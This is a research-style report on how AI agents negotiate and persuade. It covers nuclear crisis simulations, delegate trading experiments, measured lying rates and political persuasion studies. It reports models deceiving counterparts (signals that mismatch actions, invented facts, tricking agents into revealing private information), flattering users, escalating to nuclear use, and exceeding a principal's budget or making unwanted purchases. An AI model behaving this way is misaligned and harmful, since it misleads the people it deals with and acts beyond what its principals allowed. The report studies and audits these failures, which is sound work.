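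own score + (1 − λ) × counterpart's score

The language model also caps its own score, so that its offers leave something for the counterpart. When the counterpart was becoming greedier, the model set λ at around 0.9, which made a point for the counterpart worth about 0.1 points in the calculation. When the counterpart was becoming more generous, it set λ at around 0.3, which made the same point worth about 0.7.

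The solver repeats this with slightly different settings to produce a list of possible offers. For each one, the language model estimates how likely the counterpart is to accept and how well the offer fits a negotiating tactic, and ASTRA picks the offer with the highest combined score. When the score left out the chance of acceptance, 31% of talks failed, compared with 11% under the best weighting the researchers found.

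The solver always accounts for what a concession gives up, which the car sellers seemed to overlook. In talks that ended in a deal, the agent averaged 24.31 points with ASTRA and 20.75 without it. But it walked away from 16% of talks with ASTRA and 4% without it. Including those talks, its averages were 21.22 and 20.12, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 runs of each. The counterpart's average fell from 16.36 to 12.98 with ASTRA.

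ASTRA's agent walked away from 85% of talks with a counterpart instructed to be greedy, and averaged 7.9 points. It walks away when the counterpart makes no concession for three consecutive turns. That rule may help a principal who wants a reputation for firmness, but walking away was worth only 5 points in this game, so doing so probably lowered the agent's score in most of these talks.

Six negotiation experts rated ASTRA's individual offers as more strategic than its counterpart's, by 2.91 to 1.98 on a four-point scale. They did not rate whole negotiations, and ASTRA never bargained with people, though some newer agents have.

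ASTRA closes part of the gap that Cosentino and colleagues found. Within a single offer, it can avoid conceding something without getting anything in return, if it has estimated the counterpart's priorities correctly. If the counterpart doesn't state its priorities clearly when asked, ASTRA assumes they are the opposite of its own, which would produce poor offers to someone who wants the same things. It also reacts to recent offers without planning a sequence of them. Kwon and colleagues tested it only on the negotiation over camping supplies, so their results don't show how it would handle a contract with ten terms.

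### Nuclear crises in which models ignored their own warnings

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each turn, a model assessed its rival's credibility and judgment, forecast the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

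At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when a rule that simulated accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception in which Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. But according to the paper's appendix, rivals saw each signal only after the turn ended, so a false signal could affect what they expected later but couldn't mislead them about the move it described.

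The models often described a danger correctly and then acted as if it were unlikely. In one game with a deadline, Claude was winning and noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and made a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

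These threats mostly failed to make rivals back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

However, the game's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated more generally gained territory, and a side won by gaining enough of it. In games without a deadline, Claude escalated steadily and won all six of its games against other models, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its games. A move that would be reckless for a government could therefore be good play here. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few to firmly establish every pattern.

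### Why the models escalate

Payne suspects that training explains some of the differences between models. GPT-5.2, for example, may have learned restraint from human feedback, but its typical peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the cause is the models' training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve far more than how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it. Panda and Reddie add that these games provide evidence about how language models behave, not about how human leaders would.

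In September, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) that nobody yet knows why AI models escalate. In their own game, about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, the models at first set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. They avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave that side an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons.

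This suggests that the goal caused the escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's because models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

Other simulations have been less alarming than Payne's. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes some in which nuclear use usually stayed limited. They most often ended in stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining.

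How far the games escalated depended on the choice of model as well as the game's design. Under the same rules in one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic attack in a 16-turn game.

A company can create similar conditions without meaning to. For example, telling an advisor to win a contract by Friday gives it both an explicit goal and a deadline.

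### Checking whether the move follows from the analysis

An auditor who read only the analysis would probably have approved of both the informed car sellers, who knew what the buyer wanted, and Claude's warning about its own judgment. An auditor can find this kind of failure only by comparing the analysis with the move that followed.

One way to tell bad predictions from bad choices is to make the system record its predicted replies, and what each would be worth, before it recommends anything. The auditor can then redo the calculation in the machine example. If 78 scores better than 72 on the system's own numbers but the system recommends 72, it is choosing badly. If the recommendation follows from the numbers but sellers keep leaving, its predictions are probably wrong.

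Different systems will need different fixes. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek tests, GPT-5.4 chose much better when it was told what its opponent really expected, but telling the car sellers the buyer's true priorities didn't help them. Hide-and-seek required a single choice between two options, while the car negotiation required consistent choices over many turns. An auditor should therefore test whole negotiations as well as single decisions.

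The auditor can also list what the system got in return for each concession in past negotiations. Because Payne's models never conceded anything, the tests should include cases in which conceding is clearly the best move. A system that never recommends conceding in these cases has a fault that an auditor would miss by checking only how well it describes the counterpart.

Payne acknowledges that a system's written reasoning may not be what produced its move. The auditor can get firmer evidence by removing the deadline or rewording the goal, while keeping every fact about the counterpart the same, and seeing whether the recommendation changes from a mild move to a drastic one. A deadline can be a good reason to act differently, but the system should then be able to show which of the counterpart's replies it now predicts differently.

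## Choosing between advice, coaching and delegation

Unlike an advisor or a coach, a delegate usually gives its principal no chance to stop a bad move. Even so, in the most direct comparison so far, groups whose AI could act alone seemed to do best.

### Three kinds of help in one trading game

In Zhu and colleagues' chip-trading game, three players hold chips of several colors, and each player privately values the colors differently. On each turn, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones. The other two separately accept or decline, and if both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players keep whatever value they have gained.

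The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three and earned a bonus that depended on their gains. Each group played three games in random order, one with an advisor available, one with a coach and one with a delegate. The advisor, coach and delegate all ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each player decided on every turn whether to use the AI, and the other two players couldn't see whether they had.

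| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| How often players used it to make a proposal | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| How often players used it to answer a proposal | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Estimated effect on the group's total gain | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |

The other 21% of players would have chosen no AI at all.

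The last row gives the effect as a share of the largest possible total gain. Groups without AI reached 0.537 of that maximum in an earlier study, so access to a delegate apparently raised the share to about 0.62. The estimates cover everyone who had access to the AI, including people who never used it. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because people who choose to use an AI may differ from those who don't.

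The delegate's effect has a p-value of 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help, so it could be due to chance. The advisor's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.08, so the advisor could have been nearly as useful as the delegate appeared to be. The random order makes the three kinds of help comparable with each other, but the groups without AI played in a separate, earlier experiment and may have differed in other ways.

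Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's lead to what they call a human filter. Players with an advisor sent 71% of the proposals they requested without editing them, and when they did edit one, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of users with a coach changed their offer after reading its comments. When answering someone else's offer, coached users kept their first decision 96% of the time.

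This explains the coach's weak result better than the advisor's. In the advisor games, 158 accepted trades began as AI proposals, and they created an average joint value of 3.20. In the delegate games, 160 did, and they averaged 3.29. The difference was larger for trades that people proposed without help, which averaged 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' bold offers encouraged everyone to trade better. But the advisor's accepted offers were about as good and had no such effect, so something else may be responsible.

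Time pressure is one possible explanation. The model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to read and edit its suggestions. A delegate didn't have to wait for anyone to do this. In a negotiation that lasts a week, the advisor wouldn't have this handicap.

The 21.6% gain for unassisted players in the delegate games is also uncertain. It isn't significant after correction, and these players chose not to use the AI, so they may already have been better traders. The game can't show how much an AI helps one principal against an unassisted rival, because everyone in a group had access to the same kind of help.

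### Why good advice may change nothing

People can think highly of an advisor and still do what they would have done anyway. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants had a chance to win £97 and were asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without any discussion. The 572 participants included the people who gave advice, and the researchers promised to carry out the winners' decisions with real money.

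Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and it wrote about eight times as many words. Yet people who talked to the AI donated an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. None of these differences is statistically significant, though a small effect is still possible. The amount people planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave.

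The AI's tendency to agree with people may help explain this. It endorsed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90.

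A decision about a donation has no correct answer, but an advisor in a negotiation may have worked out something its principal doesn't know. The advisor may still just agree with the principal's plan. A buyer who says, "I'm thinking of offering 85," may get good reasons for offering 85. The buyer can reduce this risk by asking for a recommendation before revealing the plan, and an auditor can check whether the recommendation changes when the prompt includes a plan. The risk is harder to reduce with a coach, because a coach always sees the principal's draft before responding.

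Experienced negotiators may benefit more from advice. *AI meets Negotiation Expertise*, a podcast episode, describes an experiment in which 120 of them simulated complex business deals. When only one side had help from a language model, assisted buyers gained 48.2% more than their counterparts and assisted sellers gained 40.6% more. According to the episode, people needed to be good at both negotiating and using the model. A podcast summary is weak evidence, but these effects are far larger than those in the chip game, where the players were ordinary online recruits with a minute per turn. A company could test the effect on its own staff by giving an advisor to a random half of them in a practice negotiation.

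### Delegates against business students

Delegation makes the most sense when the AI bargains better than its principal would. PieArena tested GPT-5 in negotiations against students at the end of a business-school negotiation course.

In the property sale, the students were always the sellers. GPT-5 took an average of $120,551 of the $200,000 in gains, or 60.3%, over 68 completed deals. In half of these deals, it used a planning aid, which had it privately note what the other side seemed to want and write a plan for the round before each message. Its share was 62.4% with the aid and 58.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

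GPT-5 had no clear advantage against students in a job negotiation with seven issues, even with the planning aid. The students took 53.8% of the gains across 40 deals, which is not significantly different from an even split. The confidence interval for their share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so the two sides may not have been equally good. The students had just had lessons in this kind of negotiation, and they did it in their own time as a final assignment.

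These results favor delegation more for haggling over a price than for negotiating a complicated contract, at least if the principal is well prepared. Both comparisons leave out the talks that failed, 7 of 89 in the property sale and 4 of 55 in the job negotiation. The study also gives no direct evidence about professional negotiators, since almost none of the students had negotiated professionally.

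The choice of model makes a large difference. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the highest possible joint value. When two copies of the same model negotiated, GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 75.4%. The planning aid raised Claude's result to 90.3% and Gemini's to 86.0% but made little difference to GPT-5's. Newer models have replaced all of these, so a buyer needs results for the model on offer, with and without a planning aid.

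### How often the models lied

A delegate's false claims go out in the principal's name, with no chance to remove them first.

To measure lying, Zhu and colleagues had 13 models negotiate with each other in PieArena. An AI judge then read the transcripts and each side's private instructions, and counted three kinds of lies: invented facts (such as a boss's approval), false statements about a side's own limits, and false statements about the rules. Some of these lies are bluffs about the lowest price a side would take, and people disagree about whether such bluffs are acceptable.

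The table gives the number of lies per 100 messages without the planning aid, and each model's average share of the gains across all the negotiations.

| Model | All negotiations | Price only | Several issues | Share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 6 | 12 | 3 | 45% |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 | 7 | 52% |
| Grok 3 | 16 | 35 | 8 | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18 | 23 | 16 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 30 | 14 | 49% |
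| o4-mini-high | 20 | 47 | 6 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 | 20 | 58% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 23 | 40 | 14 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 36 | 23 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 | 23 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 38 | 31 | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 | 33 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 | 48 | 55% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that lied less over price alone, at half its rate with several issues.

Lying was associated with a small advantage. Across 3,270 deals over several issues, Zhu and colleagues found that one extra lie per message, relative to the opponent, was associated with a share of the gains 3.2 percentage points larger. Actual differences in how often models lied were much smaller. A model that told one more lie than its opponent in every four messages would be expected to gain about 0.8 points. The analysis adjusts for which models were playing, so the result isn't just due to stronger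 models lying more. However, it can't show that the lies caused the gains, and it excludes negotiations over price alone.

A principal apparently gives up little by choosing a more honest delegate. GPT-5 took the largest share of the gains with a middling rate of lying. Grok 4 took slightly more than half of the gains while lying less than a third as often as Gemini 3 Pro.

In negotiations over price alone, the planning aid cut GPT-5's rate from 29 lies per 100 messages to 13 but raised GPT-4.1's from 38 to 62. Such changes would be hard to predict, so a buyer should measure lying in the complete product rather than rely on the underlying model's rate, which may be very different.

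### Losses that principals didn't notice

A delegate's results also depend on how good the other side's delegate is. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office who were trading their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude agents then traded for them in the office's messaging system for a week, without asking anyone to approve a deal.

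Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants learned which version was real only after a final survey. The real version used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then exchanged the goods.

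For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so both differences exceed 10%. People also completed about two more deals when they had Opus. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku, with the same buyer and seller both times.

The participants didn't seem to notice the difference between the models. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. Some may have noticed a difference that a test with so few people couldn't detect. But they were able to compare their results from all four markets, which people can't do in ordinary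 life.

The participants were colleagues trading cheap items, so the effect could be larger or smaller between companies. The price comparison also covers only items that sold. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

Two other studies found that weaker agents cost their principals money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI agents of differing ability trade consumer goods with each other. Buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have with an agent as capable as the seller's, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. At that rate, a company would pay an extra $200,000 on $10 million of purchases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that more capable models gained more and were less likely to accept contracts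 that left them worse off than no deal.

User satisfaction is poor evidence that a delegate performs well. A company that buys similar goods repeatedly could test its delegate by sending a random share of its purchases to a second agent and comparing the prices.

### Friendly, firm and accommodating agents

In Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions people gave their agents. Agents told to bargain hard weren't significantly more likely to sell an item and didn't pay less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but mostly because their owners had asked for higher prices in the first place.

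*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) found in a competition at MIT that the instructions given to AI agents can matter. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then bargained with each other over furniture, rental contracts and jobs in 180,098 negotiations. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side) and dominance (firmness and pushing for one's own interests).

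Across all negotiations, warm agents gained more for themselves than cold ones and created more joint value, because they reached more deals. But when negotiations over several issues ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents did better when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer. Some agents tricked others into revealing private information.

A principal with a good alternative may therefore prefer a dominant agent, because it loses little if the negotiation fails. A principal that badly needs a deal has more reason to choose a warm agent. But Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that if the other side has very poor alternatives, it may keep negotiating however coldly the agent treats it.

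These are correlations between people's instructions and their agents' results, so warmth may not be the cause. People who asked for a friendly agent may also have written better instructions in other ways. The results of the competition and Project Deal don't necessarily conflict. The competition held the model constant and had far more negotiations, so it could detect smaller effects of instructions.

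Friendliness is also different from giving way quickly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations in which five leading models haggled over single items. Each model played both buyer and seller, and neither side knew the other's limit. A Yale-led team released the paper in April, and it is very probably the study that Newsroom America publicized that December, without naming it, in *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

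The most successful model had the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals. When selling, it opened far above its cost and then lowered its price gradually. Suppose a seller's cost is 70 and it starts at 110. A buyer who would pay 120 may accept 105, while one who can pay only 90 will wait for a lower offer. The seller can earn more from the first buyer without losing the second, even though it doesn't know which one it faces.

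Conceding quickly had the opposite result. The most accommodating model got the smallest share as a buyer and completed the fewest purchases. Perhaps a buyer that reaches its limit early has nothing left to offer when the seller expects another concession. An agent can be polite without conceding quickly, so the finding doesn't contradict the MIT result.

A high opening offer works only if the agent adjusts afterward. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the models opened at the extremes of the possible range and aimed for fixed points regardless of which side was stronger, while the people adapted to the situation. A buyer can test an agent for this in a practice negotiation by giving the person it represents a much better or worse alternative to a deal and seeing whether its offers change.

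### Deals a delegate should have refused

Bergemann and colleagues point out that leading models sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than making no deal, and keep negotiating when no deal could benefit both sides. They attribute this partly to training that rewards models for being agreeable.

PieArena tested candidate models for this weakness before including them in its experiments. It gave 232 models a property negotiation in which the seller insisted on restrictions that the buyer could not accept. Each model played both sides six times. Only 149 walked away every time, and the other 83 reached an agreement at least once.

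A delegate can also ignore a simple budget. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to get an iPhone for $500, but whose agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 and then committed to $900. Software outside the model could have prevented this by blocking any purchase above $500. That limit would work even if the agent's judgment or arithmetic was poor. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own final deal only 5% of the time, although GPT-5.2 was always right.

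A spending limit can't stop every bad purchase. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It was within his budget and suited his tastes, but he would have spotted the mistake immediately if the agent had asked him. Another agent mentioned moving into a new home, a detail it had apparently made up while imitating a person.

Training can make an agent better at refusing bad deals, but it may also make it lose good ones. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but lowered their rate of deals. A second stage, in which the models learned from the results of their own negotiations, raised the deal rate but lost some of the gains. The reward in that stage didn't teach the models to tell a sensible refusal from a missed opportunity. A vendor's claim that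 its agent closes 98% of deals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many it should have refused.

### Which kind of help suits which negotiation

A delegate suits small, frequent purchases where price is the main issue and software can enforce a limit. Mistakes cost little, and the company soon has enough deals to measure the agent's results. A one-off contract offers neither advantage, so the principal has more reason to use an advisor and approve every message. A coach makes sense when the principal knows things the AI doesn't, such as a promise made over lunch, and is willing to change their draft.

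The players who edited their advisor's proposals in the chip game may also have had good reasons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small, even trades can show the other side that a person is trustworthy. The players were strangers and had only nine turns, too few to benefit from that trust, but a manufacturer that depends on the same supplier for years might benefit.

They also propose a compromise in which the delegate sends its move after a short delay unless the principal vetoes it. They haven't tested this, and it would save little time if the principal felt obliged to check every move.

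| | What it gains | What control it costs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | No measurable gain in the chip game, though experienced negotiators may gain much more | Little, since the principal can edit or reject every move | The principal likes the advice but acts as before, or the advice repeats the principal's own plan |
| Coach | A small gain in the chip game that could be chance | Least, since the principal drafts every move | Drafts rarely change after the coach comments |
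| Delegate | The largest gain in the chip game, though it could be chance, and 60.3% of the gains against students over price | Most, since the principal may see a false claim or a bad deal only afterward | Sometimes as a broken budget or an unwanted purchase, but a worse price can go unnoticed |

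## Judging claims that political consultants can steer voters and officials

A company can compare prices to find out whether its delegate overpays. A political campaign has a harder time judging a consultant's work, because it sees only one election result and never learns what would have happened without the consultant.

Consultants also tend to merge three claims. The first is that they can profile people, for example by predicting who is anxious or undecided. The second is that they can pick the message that will move each person, which is microtargeting if they use data about that person to choose it. The third is that this changes a decision, such as a vote. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the next. A consultant might correctly identify 10,000 anxious voters and send them an ad about crime that they find unusually convincing. If nearly all of them were going to vote for the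 candidate anyway, the campaign gains almost no votes from the ad.

### What Cambridge Analytica could and couldn't do

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that closed in 2018, made all three claims. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*).

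ICO (2020) is the fullest account of what the company did. It is the letter that ended a three-year investigation by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The office's staff had examined 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents.

Cambridge Analytica did build profiles of American voters. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz that about 300,000 Facebook users took. His app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that as many as 87 million people were affected in total. Kogan predicted personality traits from what people had "liked", and his company sold Cambridge Analytica data on about 30 million American voters. Cambridge Analytica matched this data to voter files and consumer data, then scored people on traits such as partisanship and how often they voted.

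Profiling of this kind can work. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which software with access to 300 of a person's likes assessed their personality more accurately than their spouse did. But the ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Most of the company's methods came from free, standard software, and its staff doubted both the accuracy of the results and their bosses' public statements.

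The company also seems to have exaggerated how much data it had. Its marketing claimed "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The largest consumer file on the regulator's incomplete list had 3,000 data points for each of 100 million people. Adding the other consumer data, voter files, personality scores and likes brings the total to about 4,100 per person, and at most 30 million people could have been in all of these files.

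The evidence for the other two claims is much weaker. Cambridge Analytica used the scores to group similar people, whom campaigns could target with ads. The regulator suspected that campaigns, including one in the 2016 presidential election, had used some of Kogan's data, but it could not trace specific data to a specific part of any campaign. Without knowing who saw which ad because of which score, nobody can tell whether the scores improved the ads, let alone whether the ads changed votes.

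The regulator found no involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries about the UK Independence Party's data. Many people nevertheless believe that the company helped bring about Brexit, and Simchon and colleagues list the Vote Leave campaign among its projects. The data Kogan shared with the company could not have helped in the referendum, because it covered American voters.

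The letter doesn't prove that Cambridge Analytica had no effect. A former member of the parliamentary committee that requested the findings complained in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was narrow. It left out, for example, a Channel 4 News report about the Trump campaign's attempts to deter Black Americans from voting. The regulator was also looking for misuse of personal data, not trying to measure persuasion.

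### Matching a message to a personality

Researchers have since tested the company's central idea under better conditions. Simchon and colleagues showed people in Britain ten real political ads from Facebook and asked them to rate how persuasive each one was from 1 to 5. The researchers had already scored the ads on how much they should appeal to people who are open to new experiences. In two studies with 440 and 804 participants, people rated an ad slightly higher when it suited their own level of openness. When ChatGPT rewrote ads to suit people with high or low openness, the effect was less than half as large.

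The researchers calculated that a perfect match, compared with a typical mismatch, would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. They point out that a few thousand people can decide an election. But they counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad rose past the middle of the scale. A consultant could easily present the figure as 2,490 votes, although the study didn't measure votes.

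Other studies have come closer to measuring decisions. The review *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes a field experiment with more than 3.5 million people in which ads matched to personality changed what people bought. Buying is a real decision, but switching products is probably easier than switching parties. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people were willing to donate more to politicians whose AI-written messages matched their ideology. For a typical difference in how liberal people were, the amount they would give differed by about $2 out of $100.

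These experiments mostly compare a message that fits the recipient with one that doesn't. A campaign that decides against microtargeting would send everyone its best general message, which is harder to beat. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested tailored messages against that alternative in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 ten facts about each person, including age, religion, occupation and party, and its tailored messages did no better than the best untargeted one. In a later study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but tailored messages weren't demonstrably better than a single generic one.

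Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* with critics who warned against reading too much into the GPT-4 result. Their study had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later systems to do better.

Averages can also hide effects on the people a campaign most wants to reach. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) raises this objection to studies that report only the average effect of online campaigns. Its conclusion is about whether people voted, which is the kind of outcome a consultant's client should ask about.

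### How far a conversation moves people

Since 2025, larger experiments have tested AI that holds a conversation instead of writing an ad. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with people in Britain about 707 political issues. Lin and colleagues, in a *Nature* study, had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025) review both studies in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

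*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied AI that asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with debating champions and professional canvassers.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Immediate effect of AI |
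|---|---|---|---|
| British policy issues | 76,977 | Agreement, 0–100 | 9.4 points on average |
| US presidential election | 2,306 | Support for a candidate, 0–100 | 2 to 3 points |
| Canadian and Polish elections | About 1,500 and 2,100 | Support for a candidate, 0–100 | About 10 points among opponents |
| Petitions | 14,779 | Share who signed | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments |
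| AI against human persuaders | 4,055 | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | About 13 points |
| Appeal for Save the Children | 2,888 | Share of a £1 bonus donated | 21.3 percentage points |

The sample sizes for Canada and Poland come from Scientific American.

These effects are large for politics. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, told AFP (*Studies*, 2025) that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, switched their voting intention. He added that intentions aren't the same as votes. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas campaigns seldom try to persuade people so openly.

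AI also persuaded people more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI. The canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved people by 6.9 points. When canvassers from the same firm asked for donations to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for, they raised the amount given by 6.6 percentage points, less than a third of the AI's effect.

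Everyone had to type, which favors a language model over a canvasser used to talking on doorsteps. The result still weakens a consultant's case for charging extra for human persuaders in text campaigns.

### What made the difference

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' size, training and instructions, and what information the models had about the person. The gains below are in points on the 0–100 scale.

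| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Information about the person, which Cambridge Analytica was selling, helped least. No method of personalization added more than a point, even when the researchers trained models on people's politics, demographics and explanations of their views. One likely reason is that people say what matters to them during a conversation, so the chatbot gains little from having a profile beforehand. Conversation helped much more. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

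Because training can make a model more persuasive, a small campaign may not need a leading one. Picking among draft replies raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A consultant's claim of special access to the most powerful AI is therefore a weak selling point.

In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's advantage also seems to have come from the number of factual claims it made. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The researchers can't tell whether each claim persuades people a little, whether more claims make it more likely that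 one will persuade them, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 also persuaded people while mostly supplying facts.

### Opinions and actions

Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight approaches at getting them to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best approach, which let the model combine all the others.

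The versions of the AI that changed opinions most didn't get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. With only 15 and 8 versions to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, the results don't support a consultant who offers a shift in opinion as proof of a shift in behavior.

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had disagreed, but got signatures mostly from people who already sympathized. A campaign trying to raise turnout among its supporters therefore needs different evidence from one trying to persuade opponents. Signing a petition is also easy, especially for someone already being paid to take a survey.

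### How long the effect lasts

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the American election experiment. The effects lasted surprisingly long, since it was natural to expect people to return to their old views within days.

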